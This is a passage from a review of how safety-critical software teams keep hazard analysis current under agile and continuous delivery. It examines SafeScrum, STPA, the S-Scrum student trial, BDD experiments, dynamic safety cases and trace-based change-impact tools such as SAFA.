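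The app was in the lowest risk class, and no certification body examined it. The team found no unacceptable risks before or during development, but van der Veen does not report how many hazards the team identified or how long it took to update the analysis. The thesis concludes that very small companies can develop compliant safety-critical software in an agile way. The trial supports only the narrower claim that a small team can maintain a reduced set of documents for six weeks.

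### What practitioners said

In *Integration of Software Safety Assurance Principles with an Agile Development Method*, Doss (2016) describes a survey he carried out with Tim Kelly of the University of York. The 31 respondents were practitioners in health care, aerospace, railways, the car industry and the process industries, mostly in organisations of 150 people or more. Practical experience of safety-critical development was reported by 87 per cent, and of agile methods by 77 per cent. Twenty-five agreed that the two could be integrated, and three disagreed. Doss had considerable difficulty finding experts in both fields, and such experts may be more favourable to combining them than their colleagues are.

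The answers on hazard analysis were more lopsided:

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis must continue throughout the life cycle | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Software safety requirements can be defined once, at the start, and then used unchanged | 2 | 0 | 29 |
| Safety problems are identified and managed early, as they arise | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Safety or certification difficulties discovered late have caused significant overruns | 29 | 1 | 1 |
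| Software safety assurance requires knowledge at the level of the whole system | 30 | 1 | 0 |

Doss reads these answers as a challenge to SafeScrum's basic arrangement, in which a company does most of its hazard analysis outside the sprints. They also seem to contradict the claim by Stålhane and colleagues that safety requirements are "quite stable". However, the survey's wording was so extreme that even a respondent who had seen only one safety requirement change in a ten-year project would have had to disagree that requirements stay unchanged.

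For the third row, Doss writes in the summary that 50 per cent of respondents recognised that safety problems are not always identified early, and other researchers have repeated the figure. But the table of responses shows 12 out of 31, or 39 per cent, and more people agreed with the statement than disagreed.

Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018), in *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, combined a workshop for experts from six large Swedish product companies with a mapping study, a review that sorts the research on a subject into categories. They kept 34 papers from 1,986 search results. None was older than 2006, and 14 came from 2016 and 2017. The earliest papers were very positive about agile methods, while later ones discussed more of the difficulties.

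Of the 34 papers, five mentioned lower costs as a benefit and three mentioned a better safety culture. Nine mentioned the heavy demand for documentation as a problem, and nine mentioned the difficulty of planning in advance. These figures count how many papers raised each point and don't measure the size of any effect. The papers are also not independent. Two of the three that mentioned safety culture come from SafeScrum's developers, and one of those two, *Early safety analysis*, is mainly a proposal.

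In the workshop, the Swedish companies said they wanted to keep some analysis before the sprints, partly because it helped them confine safety-critical software to certain parts of the product. They had little experience of continuously developing existing products, as opposed to new ones. They also complained that they had too many layers of requirements to keep the safety requirements up to date during continuous development. No company in these studies came closer to describing analysis lag, but Kasauli and colleagues do not say how far behind the requirements were.

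In a 2018 systematic review, Heeager and Nielsen grouped the difficulties into documentation, requirements, life cycle and testing. According to van der Veen, they found that the solutions researchers had proposed often had not been proven in practice.

### A drone project that counted hazards

The best data on hazards come from the University of Notre Dame, where Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser developed Dronology, a system for controlling several drones in emergencies. *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* describes how they analysed hazards before the first sprint and again at the start of each sprint, in a process they call SafetyScrum. No regulator had to certify the product, but a drone that hit a bystander could do serious harm.

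In early 2018, the team prepared for a public demonstration of a river rescue. Six people spent about two and a half hours identifying 66 potential hazards. They left most of the hardware faults and miscellaneous dangers, such as collisions with geese, to preflight inspections, checklists or outside bodies such as the police. They selected 12 hazards to address in three sprints and wrote seven safety stories and 34 design decisions for them.

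The team found nothing in the new analysis at the start of the first sprint, probably because they had just finished the initial one. Then some members visited the river and saw how narrow the launch site was. A small error in satellite positioning could make a drone land on the edge and topple into the water. The team changed the landing procedure so that someone would check the drone's position by eye before giving the final command, and made this a priority for the second sprint.

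The team identified 66 potential hazards before the first sprint and one during it. SafeScrum's developers would expect this pattern, although Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser report the full process for only one of the three sprints. The team found the late hazard by looking at the place where people would use the product, and might not have found it by rereading its backlog.

### Who does the work, and how long it takes

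All these projects gave safety or quality work to particular people, although agile teams are supposed to share responsibility. QUMAS used its independent quality staff. The drone team had a "Safety Master" who decided whether each version was safe to release. Doss recommends that one member of the development team maintain the safety backlog and explain the relevant items at the start of each sprint. The reason is partly regulatory. Kasauli and colleagues point out that many safety standards forbid the same person from both creating and reviewing a piece of work.

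Practitioners told van der Veen that regulatory approval takes up about two full-time employees in a team of five, which is expensive for a small company. At Fris & Fruitig, the developers took turns reviewing one another's code, so a second person checked it, but that person was less independent than a separate department would be.

The time an assessment takes also depends on what the assessor wants to see. One of van der Veen's interviewees found that the auditor cared more about documented reasons for decisions than about formal process descriptions. The Swedish companies, however, complained of assessors with a "waterfall mindset".

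None of these studies measured analysis lag. A company could calculate its own from the dates in its release records and its hazard log.

### The dispute over stable baselines

An assessor certifies a particular version of a product, called a baseline. If developers keep changing the code while the assessor is reading the safety case, the certificate may cover a version that is already out of date. Many manufacturers avoid this by fixing the design early and changing it as little as possible, a practice called the "big freeze".

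Some safety experts think that hazard analysis also needs a stable design. In Doss's summary, Redmill asks how engineers can tell which safety features are important if they cannot picture the working system early on. Some agile advocates have had doubts too. Scott Ambler, who originated agile modelling, wrote in 2001, "I would be leery of applying agile modeling to life-critical systems."

The sceptics rely mostly on professional experience of certification. In Doss's survey, 13 of the 31 respondents thought that letting requirements evolve within a fixed timescale could conflict with safety-critical work, and 10 said the same of frequent delivery. The concern about fixed timescales is reasonable, because when a hazard analysis takes longer than expected, a team with a fixed deadline has to postpone the feature, cut the analysis short or release the feature without the analysis.

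At QUMAS, a hardening sprint produces a fixed version, or baseline, for each release, and the quality staff will not approve a release with open issues. One interviewee told Fitzgerald and colleagues that "Agile is a lot of small Vs", referring to the conventional V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. On this view, a project still needs a baseline, but it can last weeks instead of years.

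Whether a company can repeat an assessment every sprint depends on how long it takes. A half-day audit takes up about three per cent of a sprint of 15 working days, but a safety case that takes months to prepare cannot fit into one. None of these studies follows the repeated certification, at the pace of QUMAS's audits, of a product whose failure could kill people.

The sceptics' other objection, that piecemeal analysis misses interactions, has some support from practitioners. Thirty of Doss's 31 respondents thought software safety assurance required knowledge of the whole system, and the Swedish companies had trouble assembling an overall picture from local information. Stålhane and colleagues have no measurements to support their reply that analysts focus better on small increments.

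In the drone project, the rescue services at one point wanted to launch drones from a boat. In the analysis for that sprint, the team noticed a conflict with an existing command that sent a drone back to its launch coordinates. If the boat had moved, the drone would land in the water, and even if it hadn't, a positioning error could bring the drone down on someone on board. The team changed the command so that drones would return to a safe place on the river bank. Although the analysts were looking at a small increment, they found the hazard because SafetyScrum requires them to consider how new features interact with old ones.

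The Dronology team missed another interaction, in the feature that let a human operator take control of a drone with a handheld device. The team had tested this feature and used it on numerous flights, but when a new operator took over with the throttle fully down, the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team's preliminary hazard analysis, which took about 80 person-hours, had not prevented the crash either, so the crash is not good evidence that analysing the whole system in advance would have worked better.

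Nobody in these studies compared the two approaches on the same product. After ten sprints, for example, a company could have analysts who have not seen the earlier results analyze the whole product, then count the hazards that only they find.

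## STPA inside every sprint, 2016–2018

SafeScrum's developers kept the main hazard analysis outside the sprints, partly because they doubted that programmers could do it well. In *Towards applying a safety analysis and verification method based on STPA*, Wang and Wagner (2016) of the University of Stuttgart proposed instead that a Scrum team should repeat the analysis in every sprint.

They needed a method that works while the design is still changing, so they chose STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts who use STPA begin with who or what controls the process, which commands the controller gives, and what information it relies on, rather than with the parts that might break.

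### The four steps on a door lock

Suppose an electric latch holds a flat's front door shut. A battery-powered controller releases the latch when the resident taps "open" in a phone app or someone inside presses an exit button. While the latch is released, anyone can push the door open. A sensor reports to the controller whether the door is open or closed. The lock is invented, but the STPA steps come from the handbook by Leveson and Thomas.

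In the first step, the analyst lists the losses to prevent, here injury or death (L-1) and theft (L-2), and then the hazards that could lead to them:

- H-1: Someone the resident has not admitted can open the door from outside (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: People inside cannot get out (L-1).

"The latch jams" is only one cause of H-2, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a design constraint, such as "people inside must be able to get out".

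The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. The resident sends requests through the app to the controller, which can send the latch only one command, "release". Feedback goes the other way, with the door sensor reporting to the controller and the app showing the resident whether the door is shut. A controller's information about the process is its *process model*, and many accidents begin when this model is wrong.

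The third step is to find the *unsafe control actions*, cases where giving or not giving a command leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds: the command is missing, given when it should not be, mistimed, or applied for the wrong duration.

| Label | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | The controller does not release the latch when someone inside presses the exit button | H-2 |
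| U2 | The controller releases the latch when no resident wants the door open | H-1 |
| U3 | The controller releases the latch more than two seconds after someone inside presses the button | H-2 |
| U4 | The controller ends the release before the person leaving has opened the door | H-2 |
| U5 | The controller keeps the latch released after the door has closed | H-1 |

Each row has to state the circumstances, because a command that was always unsafe would never have been put into the design.

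Finally, the analyst writes *loss scenarios* that explain how each row could happen. For U5, suppose the controller ends a release when the sensor reports that the door has closed. If the sensor's magnet has slipped, that report never arrives and the latch stays released all night, even though the software works as its programmer intended. The analyst also considers correct commands that have no effect, such as when a swollen door presses on the latch and jams it.

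These scenarios lead to design requirements. The slipped magnet suggests that a release should end after ten seconds, whatever the sensor reports. The analyst must then check this limit against U4, since someone with a pushchair may need longer. The swollen door suggests a better latch, and H-2 in general suggests a mechanical handle on the inside. Leveson and Thomas would keep U1 in the table even with the handle fitted, because STPA assumes the worst case and the handle could break.

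### What a new feature changes

Some weeks later, the product owner adds a feature: the latch should release by itself when the resident's phone comes within two metres. The losses and hazards stay the same. The control structure gains an arrow for the phone's distance, and the controller now has to infer from that distance whether anyone wants to come in. All five unsafe control actions remain correctly worded, but three of them have new causes:

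| Row | New loss scenario |
|---|---|
| U1, no release for someone leaving | The constant radio search for the phone drains the battery |
| U2, release that no resident wants | The resident walks past the door inside the flat while a stranger stands outside |
| U3, late release | None, if the timing test still passes |
| U4, release ends too soon | None |
| U5, latch stays released | The phone lies on a table beside the door, so a new release starts whenever the last one ends |

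In row U5, the ten-second limit is still in the code and still passes its test, but it no longer prevents the hazard.

An analyst who followed the new arrow would quickly reach U2 and U5, which concern releasing the latch for a resident. U1 is easier to miss because it has nothing to do with phones, and the battery does not appear in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that control structures usually leave out purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are. But their checklist of causes includes power failure, so an analyst who rechecked every row against it would probably notice the battery. That takes a few minutes with five rows, but a team with several hundred will be tempted to reopen only the rows that look relevant.

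The work can also grow quickly for a single command. In *Safety in Agile Software Projects*, a talk for embedded-software engineers, Wagner (2018) used a table of conditions to judge when an adaptive cruise control may accelerate. Acceleration is hazardous when the car ahead is too close, or when the road is clear but the driver is not in the seat. Two yes-or-no conditions have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. An analyst can judge many of these together, as Wagner did by treating a short distance as hazardous wherever the driver was. Even so, a small feature that adds one condition can double the number of cases for a command.

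### Starting from a rough design

An FMEA of the lock would have to wait for a parts list. An STPA analyst needs at least one controller, one command and one controlled process to start looking for unsafe control actions. For the lock, these are the controller, the "release" command and the latch. The control structure shows that the resident can send a request, but the analyst need not specify whether it goes over Bluetooth or through a server.

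Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before engineers have made such choices, so that it can guide them. Their main example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. They begin with a flight crew and a braking subsystem, then add an electronic control unit, and later divide it into an automatic-braking controller and a hydraulic controller. They add sensors and actuators, the devices that carry out commands, only when they write the loss scenarios.

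This suits an agile team because the team can begin the analysis in the first week, and because a change of detail often leaves the upper levels unchanged. If the lock's manufacturer switched to another make of latch, for example, the analyst would mainly have to review the scenarios. However, a rough diagram gives only rough results, so the team still has to analyse the details when it settles them. This spreads the work over many sprints but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

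### STPA against fault trees and FMEA

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they knew of, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. An experiment at Stuttgart supports the claim about causes, at least in part, but not the claim about cost. The experiment, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA on three systems: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

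The participants were 21 students, 16 of them at master's level, and most had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. Before each task, the students had two hours of training. They then had up to two hours to identify software safety requirements, first individually and then as a group, agreeing on a common list.

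| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, but rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA.

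Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the true requirements that a method found. But the three averages add up to 100 per cent, so the researchers must have counted duplicates separately, unless no two methods found the same requirement. The figure therefore shows which method produced the longest lists, not how many requirements each one missed, and it comes from only nine group reports.

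The STPA groups produced about 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups in about 23 per cent more time, so their output per minute was slightly higher, although the researchers concluded that STPA was less efficient because it took longer. Total effort is a more useful measure for a team with short sprints. Seven beginners working for 116 minutes spent about 13.5 person-hours on a first analysis of a small system. The researchers did not measure how long it takes to update an analysis after a change, which is the task that recurs every sprint.

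### S-Scrum

Wang and Wagner modified SafeScrum and called the result S-Scrum, which is unrelated to the Notre Dame drone project's SafetyScrum. They kept the first four phases of IEC 61508, the separate safety backlog, the safety expert and the practice of writing tests before code.

S-Scrum uses STPA in three places. During a sprint, the safety expert analyses the emerging design, and the team uses the results in its next design decisions. At the end of the sprint, the expert applies STPA to the increment, in place of SafeScrum's RAMS validation. After the last sprint, STPA replaces the final validation of the whole product, as *Toward integrating a system theoretic safety analysis in an agile development process* also proposed. S-Scrum schedules a search for hazards in every sprint, whereas SafeScrum reopens its main analysis only if someone notices a new hazard.

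Replacing RAMS validation with STPA at the end of the sprint removes the check that the product meets its requirements, because STPA is a way of finding requirements. An analyst could correctly conclude that the latch must close after ten seconds without learning whether it does. The 2016 proposal called for model checking to verify this, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the software for states that break a rule. In *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development*, Wang and Wagner (2018) later objected that agile teams usually have no suitable model and that formal notation makes it harder for people to discuss safety. In the trial of S-Scrum, the team checked safety requirements with acceptance tests at the end of each sprint.

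### Sixteen sprints on a smart home

The trial was a student project at Stuttgart that ran from 31 March 2016 to 31 March 2017. Fourteen bachelor's students connected a coffee machine, a lighting alarm, a self-parking vehicle, a door opener and a smoke alarm through one server. They worked in 16 three-week sprints and met twice a week instead of daily. Wang, Ramadani and Wagner took part in the project, watched the team and collected its records for *An Exploratory Study of Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017).

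For the first five sprints, the students used ordinary Scrum and did no safety analysis. The researchers wanted them to learn Scrum first, and later wrote that this had taken a lot of time. STPA began in sprint 6, when the oldest features had existed for about 12 weeks. In sprints 6 and 7, the safety expert ran STPA twice per sprint and entered the hazards and requirements in the safety backlog:

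| | Sprint 6 | Sprint 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 6 | 10 |
| Hazards mitigated | 3 | 6 |
| Safety requirements found | 15 | 24 |
| Safety requirements rejected | 1 | 1 |

The team found hazards faster than it mitigated them. If the second column counts only new hazards, seven of the 16 were still open after sprint 7. If it includes those from sprint 6, four of ten were. Either number is higher than the three left open after sprint 6. Part of the difference arises because the expert counted mitigated hazards before the next STPA, which left the developers little time to address any found late in a sprint. The team probably also found hazards unusually quickly at first, after 15 weeks without any analysis. Still, faster analysis only lengthens the hazard log unless the team also sets aside sprint time for mitigation.

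Wang and colleagues regard these figures as evidence that S-Scrum made the product safer. That is a reasonable guess, since nobody had looked for hazards before, but they compared S-Scrum only with doing no hazard analysis. Nobody analysed the finished product independently to see what the expert had missed. A single STPA at the start of the project, or a HAZOP, might have found the same hazards.

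### Safety requirements that arrived after planning

In sprint 8, 12 of the developers answered questionnaires about how agile the work was, and in sprint 9 the researchers interviewed five developers and the Scrum master. The developers rated S-Scrum as slightly less agile than ordinary Scrum. The researchers identified six problems. The most serious for a team trying to keep its analysis current was that safety requirements came too late.

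S-Scrum's safety expert was still analysing the design after sprint planning, so some requirements appeared after the team had committed its time. The developers then had to drop planned work or leave the new requirement for the next sprint. This probably explains why managers, including the safety expert, changed the team's priorities mid-sprint, which was another of the six problems.

Two problems were that the team planned too little at the start of each sprint and that planning took too long. Both can be true if people spend most of a long meeting working out what the safety requirements mean and have little time left to plan the work. The remaining problems were poor communication between the developers and the safety expert, and vague criteria for when an item was complete. A developer can test whether a latch closes within ten seconds, but it is hard to tell when an item like "make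 the door opener safe" is finished.

For sprints 10 and 11, the researchers changed the process in several ways:

- One student became an internal safety expert within the development team, while the product owner acted as an external safety expert.
- The two experts met before sprint planning, so that they could bring safety requirements to the planning meeting.
- They also held a safety meeting every week.
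- In sprint planning, the team discussed requirements and completion criteria together.
- The team based its safety stories on the commands in the STPA.

The team also added broad safety goals to its map of planned features, and the researchers suggested an agile safety plan based on STPA.

The meeting before planning is the most useful of these changes because it directly addresses the cause of the delay. The researchers discussed the new process with a Scrum master and a product owner from EPLAN, a German engineering-software company. The two said that EPLAN's teams held a technical meeting with the relevant experts before sprint planning and began refining the next sprint's items during the current one. Wang and colleagues suggested doing the same with safety requirements. With three-week sprints, the analyst could then examine a feature up to three weeks before anyone built it, although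 the team might change the design in the meantime.

EPLAN's employees were more cautious about the internal safety expert. They liked having people with deep knowledge in the team, but said a company would have to consider training, responsibility and the person's career. They also saw less conflict over priorities than the students had, partly because their products had relatively few non-functional requirements, and they would count safety as one of these. EPLAN is therefore a more useful source on planning than on safety-critical work.

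### The second round

The new arrangement initially led to less analysis. In sprint 10, the internal expert was still learning STPA, so the team ran the analysis once instead of twice and found fewer safety requirements than in sprint 7. In sprint 11, the team returned to two analyses and the number of requirements rose. It rejected no requirements in sprint 10 and two in sprint 11.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the revised process was generally better at ensuring safety. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that two analyses find more requirements than one. The number of requirements depends on how dangerous the new features are, how thoroughly the expert searches and how finely the expert divides the findings into separate requirements. A rising count can therefore mean better analysis, a riskier product or just more time spent.

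The developers' ratings of the process remained mostly good, but their score for technical design fell slightly. Much of the cooperation between design and safety now depended on one student, and the researchers recommended more contact between the external expert and the rest of the team. Only eight developers answered the second questionnaire, down from 12 for the first. All eight were volunteers, so people who disliked the changes may have been less likely to reply.

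In sprints 6 and 7, one of the researchers was both product owner and safety expert. That person was responsible for ordering the functional work, finding hazards that might delay it, and helping to evaluate the process. Appointing an internal safety expert in the second round reduced this conflict of roles but did not remove it, because the product owner remained the external expert. The researchers also had some influence over the students' grades, and tried to limit its effect by keeping their study separate from the final examination of the product.

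The study's safety counts come from four sprints, or 12 weeks. They show that a student team can run STPA every week or two and act on some of the results, but the period was too short to tell whether the analysis would become harder to maintain as the product grew. Wang and colleagues also did not check S-Scrum against IEC 61508, so a company could not use their results to persuade an assessor.

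### Turning unsafe control actions into tests

Wang and Wagner blamed some of the trial's difficulties on its late acceptance tests. For their 2018 experiment, they combined STPA with *behaviour-driven development* (BDD). In BDD, people describe each test in ordinary language, giving a starting situation, an event and an expected result. A programmer then connects the description to code that runs the test automatically. A business analyst, a safety analyst and a developer write the descriptions together.

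In one of their examples, the unsafe control action is that a self-parking vehicle does not stop immediately when there is an obstacle ahead. The corresponding test is: given that the vehicle is parking itself, when its ultrasonic sensor reports that the distance ahead has fallen to the threshold, then the vehicle stops immediately. A test for the door lock could start with a phone on the hall table and a closed door, and require the latch to stay locked. If a later feature made the latch open again, the automatic test would fail within minutes, before anyone had reread the hazard analysis.

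Wang and Wagner tested the combination with 44 students on a software engineering course. Half used BDD, and the others wrote acceptance tests in plain text and ran them by hand. Both groups worked on simplified Java code for two Lego systems, a self-parking vehicle and one that stops and starts at crossroads. The researchers had planted faults in the code and supplied a list of 30 unsafe control actions. The students spent 30 minutes writing tests and 30 running them. In the last 30 minutes, they took turns as a developer explaining the tests and a business analyst asking questions, and then rated the communication.

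| Average for each system | BDD | Manual acceptance tests | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety items tested per minute | 0.52 and 0.69 | 0.58 and 0.67 | No |
| Code coverage score | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.02 | No |
| Fault detection score | 0.90 and 0.93 | 0.89 and 0.85 | No |
| Communication, from −2 to +2 | 1.27 and 1.18 | −0.05 and 0.01 | Yes |

BDD had a clear advantage only in communication. The researchers report an effect size of 2.9 for the first system, but their published averages and standard deviations imply one closer to 1.3, which is still large. Students who used BDD more often said that the tests were clearly documented, that realistic examples made them think harder and that they understood the requirements. BDD might therefore help with the poor communication in the smart-home project. However, the ratings came from students playing roles who knew which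 method they had used. The ratings do not show that a safety expert and a developer would miss fewer hazards using BDD.

The equal scores for speed and fault detection are weak evidence against BDD. Students using BDD spent between a quarter and half of their time on the tool's rules for naming and organising tests, which a regular user would already know. The code was also so simple that people could find the faults by reading it. Finally, the students wrote tests for finished code, although BDD teams are supposed to write them first. The experiment therefore could not show one of BDD's main benefits for a safety team, which is settling what the software must not do before anyone programs it.

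In a pilot study, Wang and Wagner gave six master's students a full STPA report, with all its losses, hazards and system-level requirements, and the students found it too complicated. For the main experiment, the researchers cut the report down to the unsafe control actions and the variables and algorithms behind them. Developers in a short sprint probably need a similar extract, but someone still has to maintain the complete analysis, because it contains the links that show why each test exists.

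Wang's doctoral thesis, *System-theoretic safety analysis in agile software development* (2018), presents S-Scrum as a response to the constantly changing architecture of agile projects and describes safety analysis as a particular bottleneck. By December of that year, when Wagner presented the process to practitioners, it included BDD, the meeting before sprint planning and regular safety meetings. STPA had also moved into the preparation before the first sprint, a stage in which the smart-home students had done no safety analysis. Wang had joined Bosch by then, but the evidence for S-Scrum still came from students, and a trial in industry remained future work.

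## From sprints to continuous delivery: traceable safety cases and DevSafeOps, 2015–2026

SafeScrum and S-Scrum rely on the safety engineer having a fixed version to examine at the end of a sprint. In continuous delivery, a team releases each change as soon as it passes the automated tests, so no version stays current for long. If the team releases five times a day and an analysis takes two working days, ten newer versions will be out by the time the analyst finishes.

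Without a sprint boundary, the team needs another signal that a hazard analysis is due. A code change can provide that signal if the team records which hazards each piece of code affects. So can the product in use, if someone measures whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

### Safety claims tied to measurements

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed the second approach for engineered systems, using an example from aviation. Engineers write a conventional safety case before the system enters service, when they can only estimate how often a part will fail or how quickly a crew will react. In a *dynamic safety case*, they connect claims based on these estimates to live measurements and add rules for when someone must reopen a claim.

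For example, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. A rule might have required Boeing to reopen the hazard assessment if flight data showed slower responses, but unwanted activations were so rare that the first useful measurements would probably have come from the Lion Air aircraft that crashed.

The rule also needs a sensible threshold. Suppose a safety case claims that a sensor fails at most once in 10,000 flight hours, and the fleet flies 1,000 hours a week. A sensor that just meets the claim would fail about once every ten weeks, so a rule that reopens the claim after a single failure would often waste engineers' time. Suppose they wait for three failures within ten weeks instead. A sensor that just meets the claim has about an 8 per cent chance of failing that many times. A sensor that fails five times as often has about an 88 per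 cent chance, but its third failure comes after six weeks on average. With weekly releases, the sensor's software could have changed six times by then.

The 2015 paper was a proposal and identified what a formal version would still need. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes a later variant that divides the safety case into modules, for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) still described extending safety cases to updates made in operation as ongoing work. Other researchers have adapted the idea to AI models.

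### Following the links from a change

A developer who has just changed some code needs to know which hazards the change might affect before any measurements arrive. Trace links, which SafeScrum and QUMAS also used, are meant to show this. In the Dronology project, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser linked the hazard of inaccurate satellite positions to a safety story requiring each drone's position to be accurate to within one metre. They linked that story to design decisions, such as using two independent ways of locating a drone in a city. Developers then tagged each code submission with the number of the design decision it implemented.

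The team also linked features to the safety stories they depended on. Flying several drones together depended on accurate positions, so the links showed that the team shouldn't release that feature before the safety story on positions.

With these links in place, re-analysis becomes a search through a graph:

1. List every item that has changed since the last analysed version, including deleted items.
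2. From each one, follow the links towards the hazards and mark everything on the way. Use the links from both versions, because a deleted item has none in the new version.
3. From each hazard reached, follow the links back down and mark the designs, tests and other evidence that its treatment relies on.
4. Have an analyst review the marked items and confirm or revise each one.
5. Add any revised items to the list and repeat until there are no more revisions.

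A computer can search even a graph with 100,000 links in a moment, because it needs to visit each link only once in each direction. The fourth step takes almost all the time.

### A drone that checks the airspace less often

In *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) give the example of a rescue drone that must stay out of restricted airspace, where it could collide with other aircraft. An earlier version checked for restrictions continuously during autonomous flight. To save resources, developers replaced this with a single check whenever the drone planned a new flight path.

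| Item | Content | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A monitoring service gives way to an on-demand one | Changed |
| Design decision | One check per flight path replaces continuous checks | Changed |
| Safety requirement | In autonomous mode, the drone fetches airspace data | Marked |
| Basic fault in the fault tree | The drone uses stale airspace data | Marked |
| Higher-level fault | The drone flies itself into restricted airspace | Marked |
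| Acceptance test | Checks that the higher-level fault does not occur | Marked |
| Safety case | Uses the fault tree as evidence that the hazard is under control | Marked |

The safety requirement requires the drone to fetch the data but doesn't specify how often, so the new design still meets it. An analyst who stopped there would miss the problem, which appears at the next link, the fault of using stale data.

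As an invented example, suppose a flight lasts 25 minutes and the old design checked every ten seconds. Its data could be at most about ten seconds old, but the new design's could be 25 minutes old. If the authorities closed the airspace for a medical flight five minutes after the drone took off, the drone might fly the remaining 20 minutes without receiving the update. The acceptance test could still pass if it only covered closures made before take-off.

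The analyst might therefore limit the age of the data to 30 seconds and add a test that closes the airspace during a flight. Because the requirement has changed, the search runs again and leads to the new design, which breaks the limit.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also want developers to record why they made a change and which alternatives they considered. An analyst could then see that the single check was meant to save resources and ask whether anyone had thought about restrictions issued during a flight. The researchers were still building the tools for this in 2023.

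The search could not yet separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Renaming a variable in the airspace code could mark the same chain of items as a harmful change. If a team makes 50 changes a week, each change marks seven items, and each item takes five minutes to review, the team spends about 29 hours a week reviewing. Reviewing an item once for several changes saves time and helps the team notice changes that are dangerous only in combination.

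### Two experiments on comparing versions

In a 2018 study that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite, safety experts said they had no effective way to manage change in a safety case. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents SAFA, a tool built to help with this. For each hazard, SAFA collects the linked requirements, designs, code and tests from two versions of a product and displays them in one tree. It colours additions green, deletions red and modifications blue, and adds warnings and suggested actions.

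The researchers tried SAFA on two versions of Dronology. From the first version to the second, the code grew from 49,400 to 73,591 lines, and the number of design decisions rose from 224 to 283. Two researchers who knew the system well went through 13 hazards and listed the changes that might affect safety. They found such changes for eight hazards, and SAFA displayed all of those changes with the intended warnings.

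One of these changes concerned drones that flew too close together. The first version told them to stop and hover, but field tests showed that they could not stop in time, so the second version made them slow down gradually. Another change affected the safety case's evidence, because the team's simulator turned out to handle the new steering commands incorrectly and its results no longer supported the case.

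In the second experiment, ten people with industrial experience each assessed six hazards, three with SAFA's combined tree and three with two separate trees. One group started with the combined tree and the other with the separate trees. With separate trees, participants identified 80.6 per cent of the potential problems. With the combined tree, they noticed every coloured change and worked faster, and all but one preferred it.

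These results show that colour helps people notice changes. They are much weaker evidence that people judge the changes correctly, because someone can notice a changed file and still wrongly conclude that the change is harmless. The perfect score in the first experiment is unsurprising, since the changes were in linked records, which the tool was built to compare. More than 2,500 hours of work went into the second version, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a team would use SAFA carefully on small changes every week.

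SAFA also needs good trace links to start from. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering tools for safety cases, cites earlier research in which practitioners handled the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes without any trace information.

### Hazards that no link leads to

The search can find only hazards that are already recorded. When the rescue services wanted to launch drones from a boat, no recorded hazard covered a launch point that had moved. A search starting from the new feature would therefore have missed the danger that Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser found in their sprint analysis.

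If a search finds no affected hazards, the change may be harmless, but someone may also have forgotten a link or overlooked a new hazard. SAFA can catch some forgotten links by warning when, say, a design decision has no code attached. To catch new hazards, a team should send any feature without a link to a hazard to an analyst instead of releasing it automatically.

Some changes never enter the code repository. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warned that a small change in an operator's role or behaviour can look harmless and still undermine a safety argument. Someone has to notice and record such a change before the search for affected parts of the safety case can start.

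If the analysis isn't finished, the team can restrict how people use the new feature. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser use the term *safety debt* for safety work postponed to get a release out. Dronology could fly several drones at once before its collision avoidance was dependable, so the team allowed test flights only on routes that did not overlap. Such a restriction makes the analysis lag less dangerous, though not shorter, provided it stays in place until the safety work is done.

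### An automated pipeline at Siemens

Marc Zeller of Siemens wanted to automate more of the analysis itself. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021), he outlined a pipeline that starts from a machine-readable model of the hardware and software. Engineers assign each safety requirement to a part of this model.

The pipeline then builds the fault trees. Each component has its own tree, a *component fault tree*, with inputs and outputs for the failures it can receive or pass on. A program connects these trees the way the design connects the components. When an engineer changes the design, the program can rebuild the whole tree.

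This would prevent the mistake in the earlier fault tree example, where the old tree still showed two parts as independent after a change had given them a shared power supply. If the new model includes the supply and its failures, the rebuilt tree will include them too, without anyone having to remember that the two parts are connected. But if an engineer leaves the supply out of the model, the rebuilt tree will contain the same mistake.

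Next, the pipeline generates tests from the fault trees. Small programs called data probes change values inside the running system, for instance to imitate a broken sensor, and check whether the safety mechanism responds. The pipeline adds the results as evidence to a safety case, which is also a linked model. Assessors can examine the latest version at any time.

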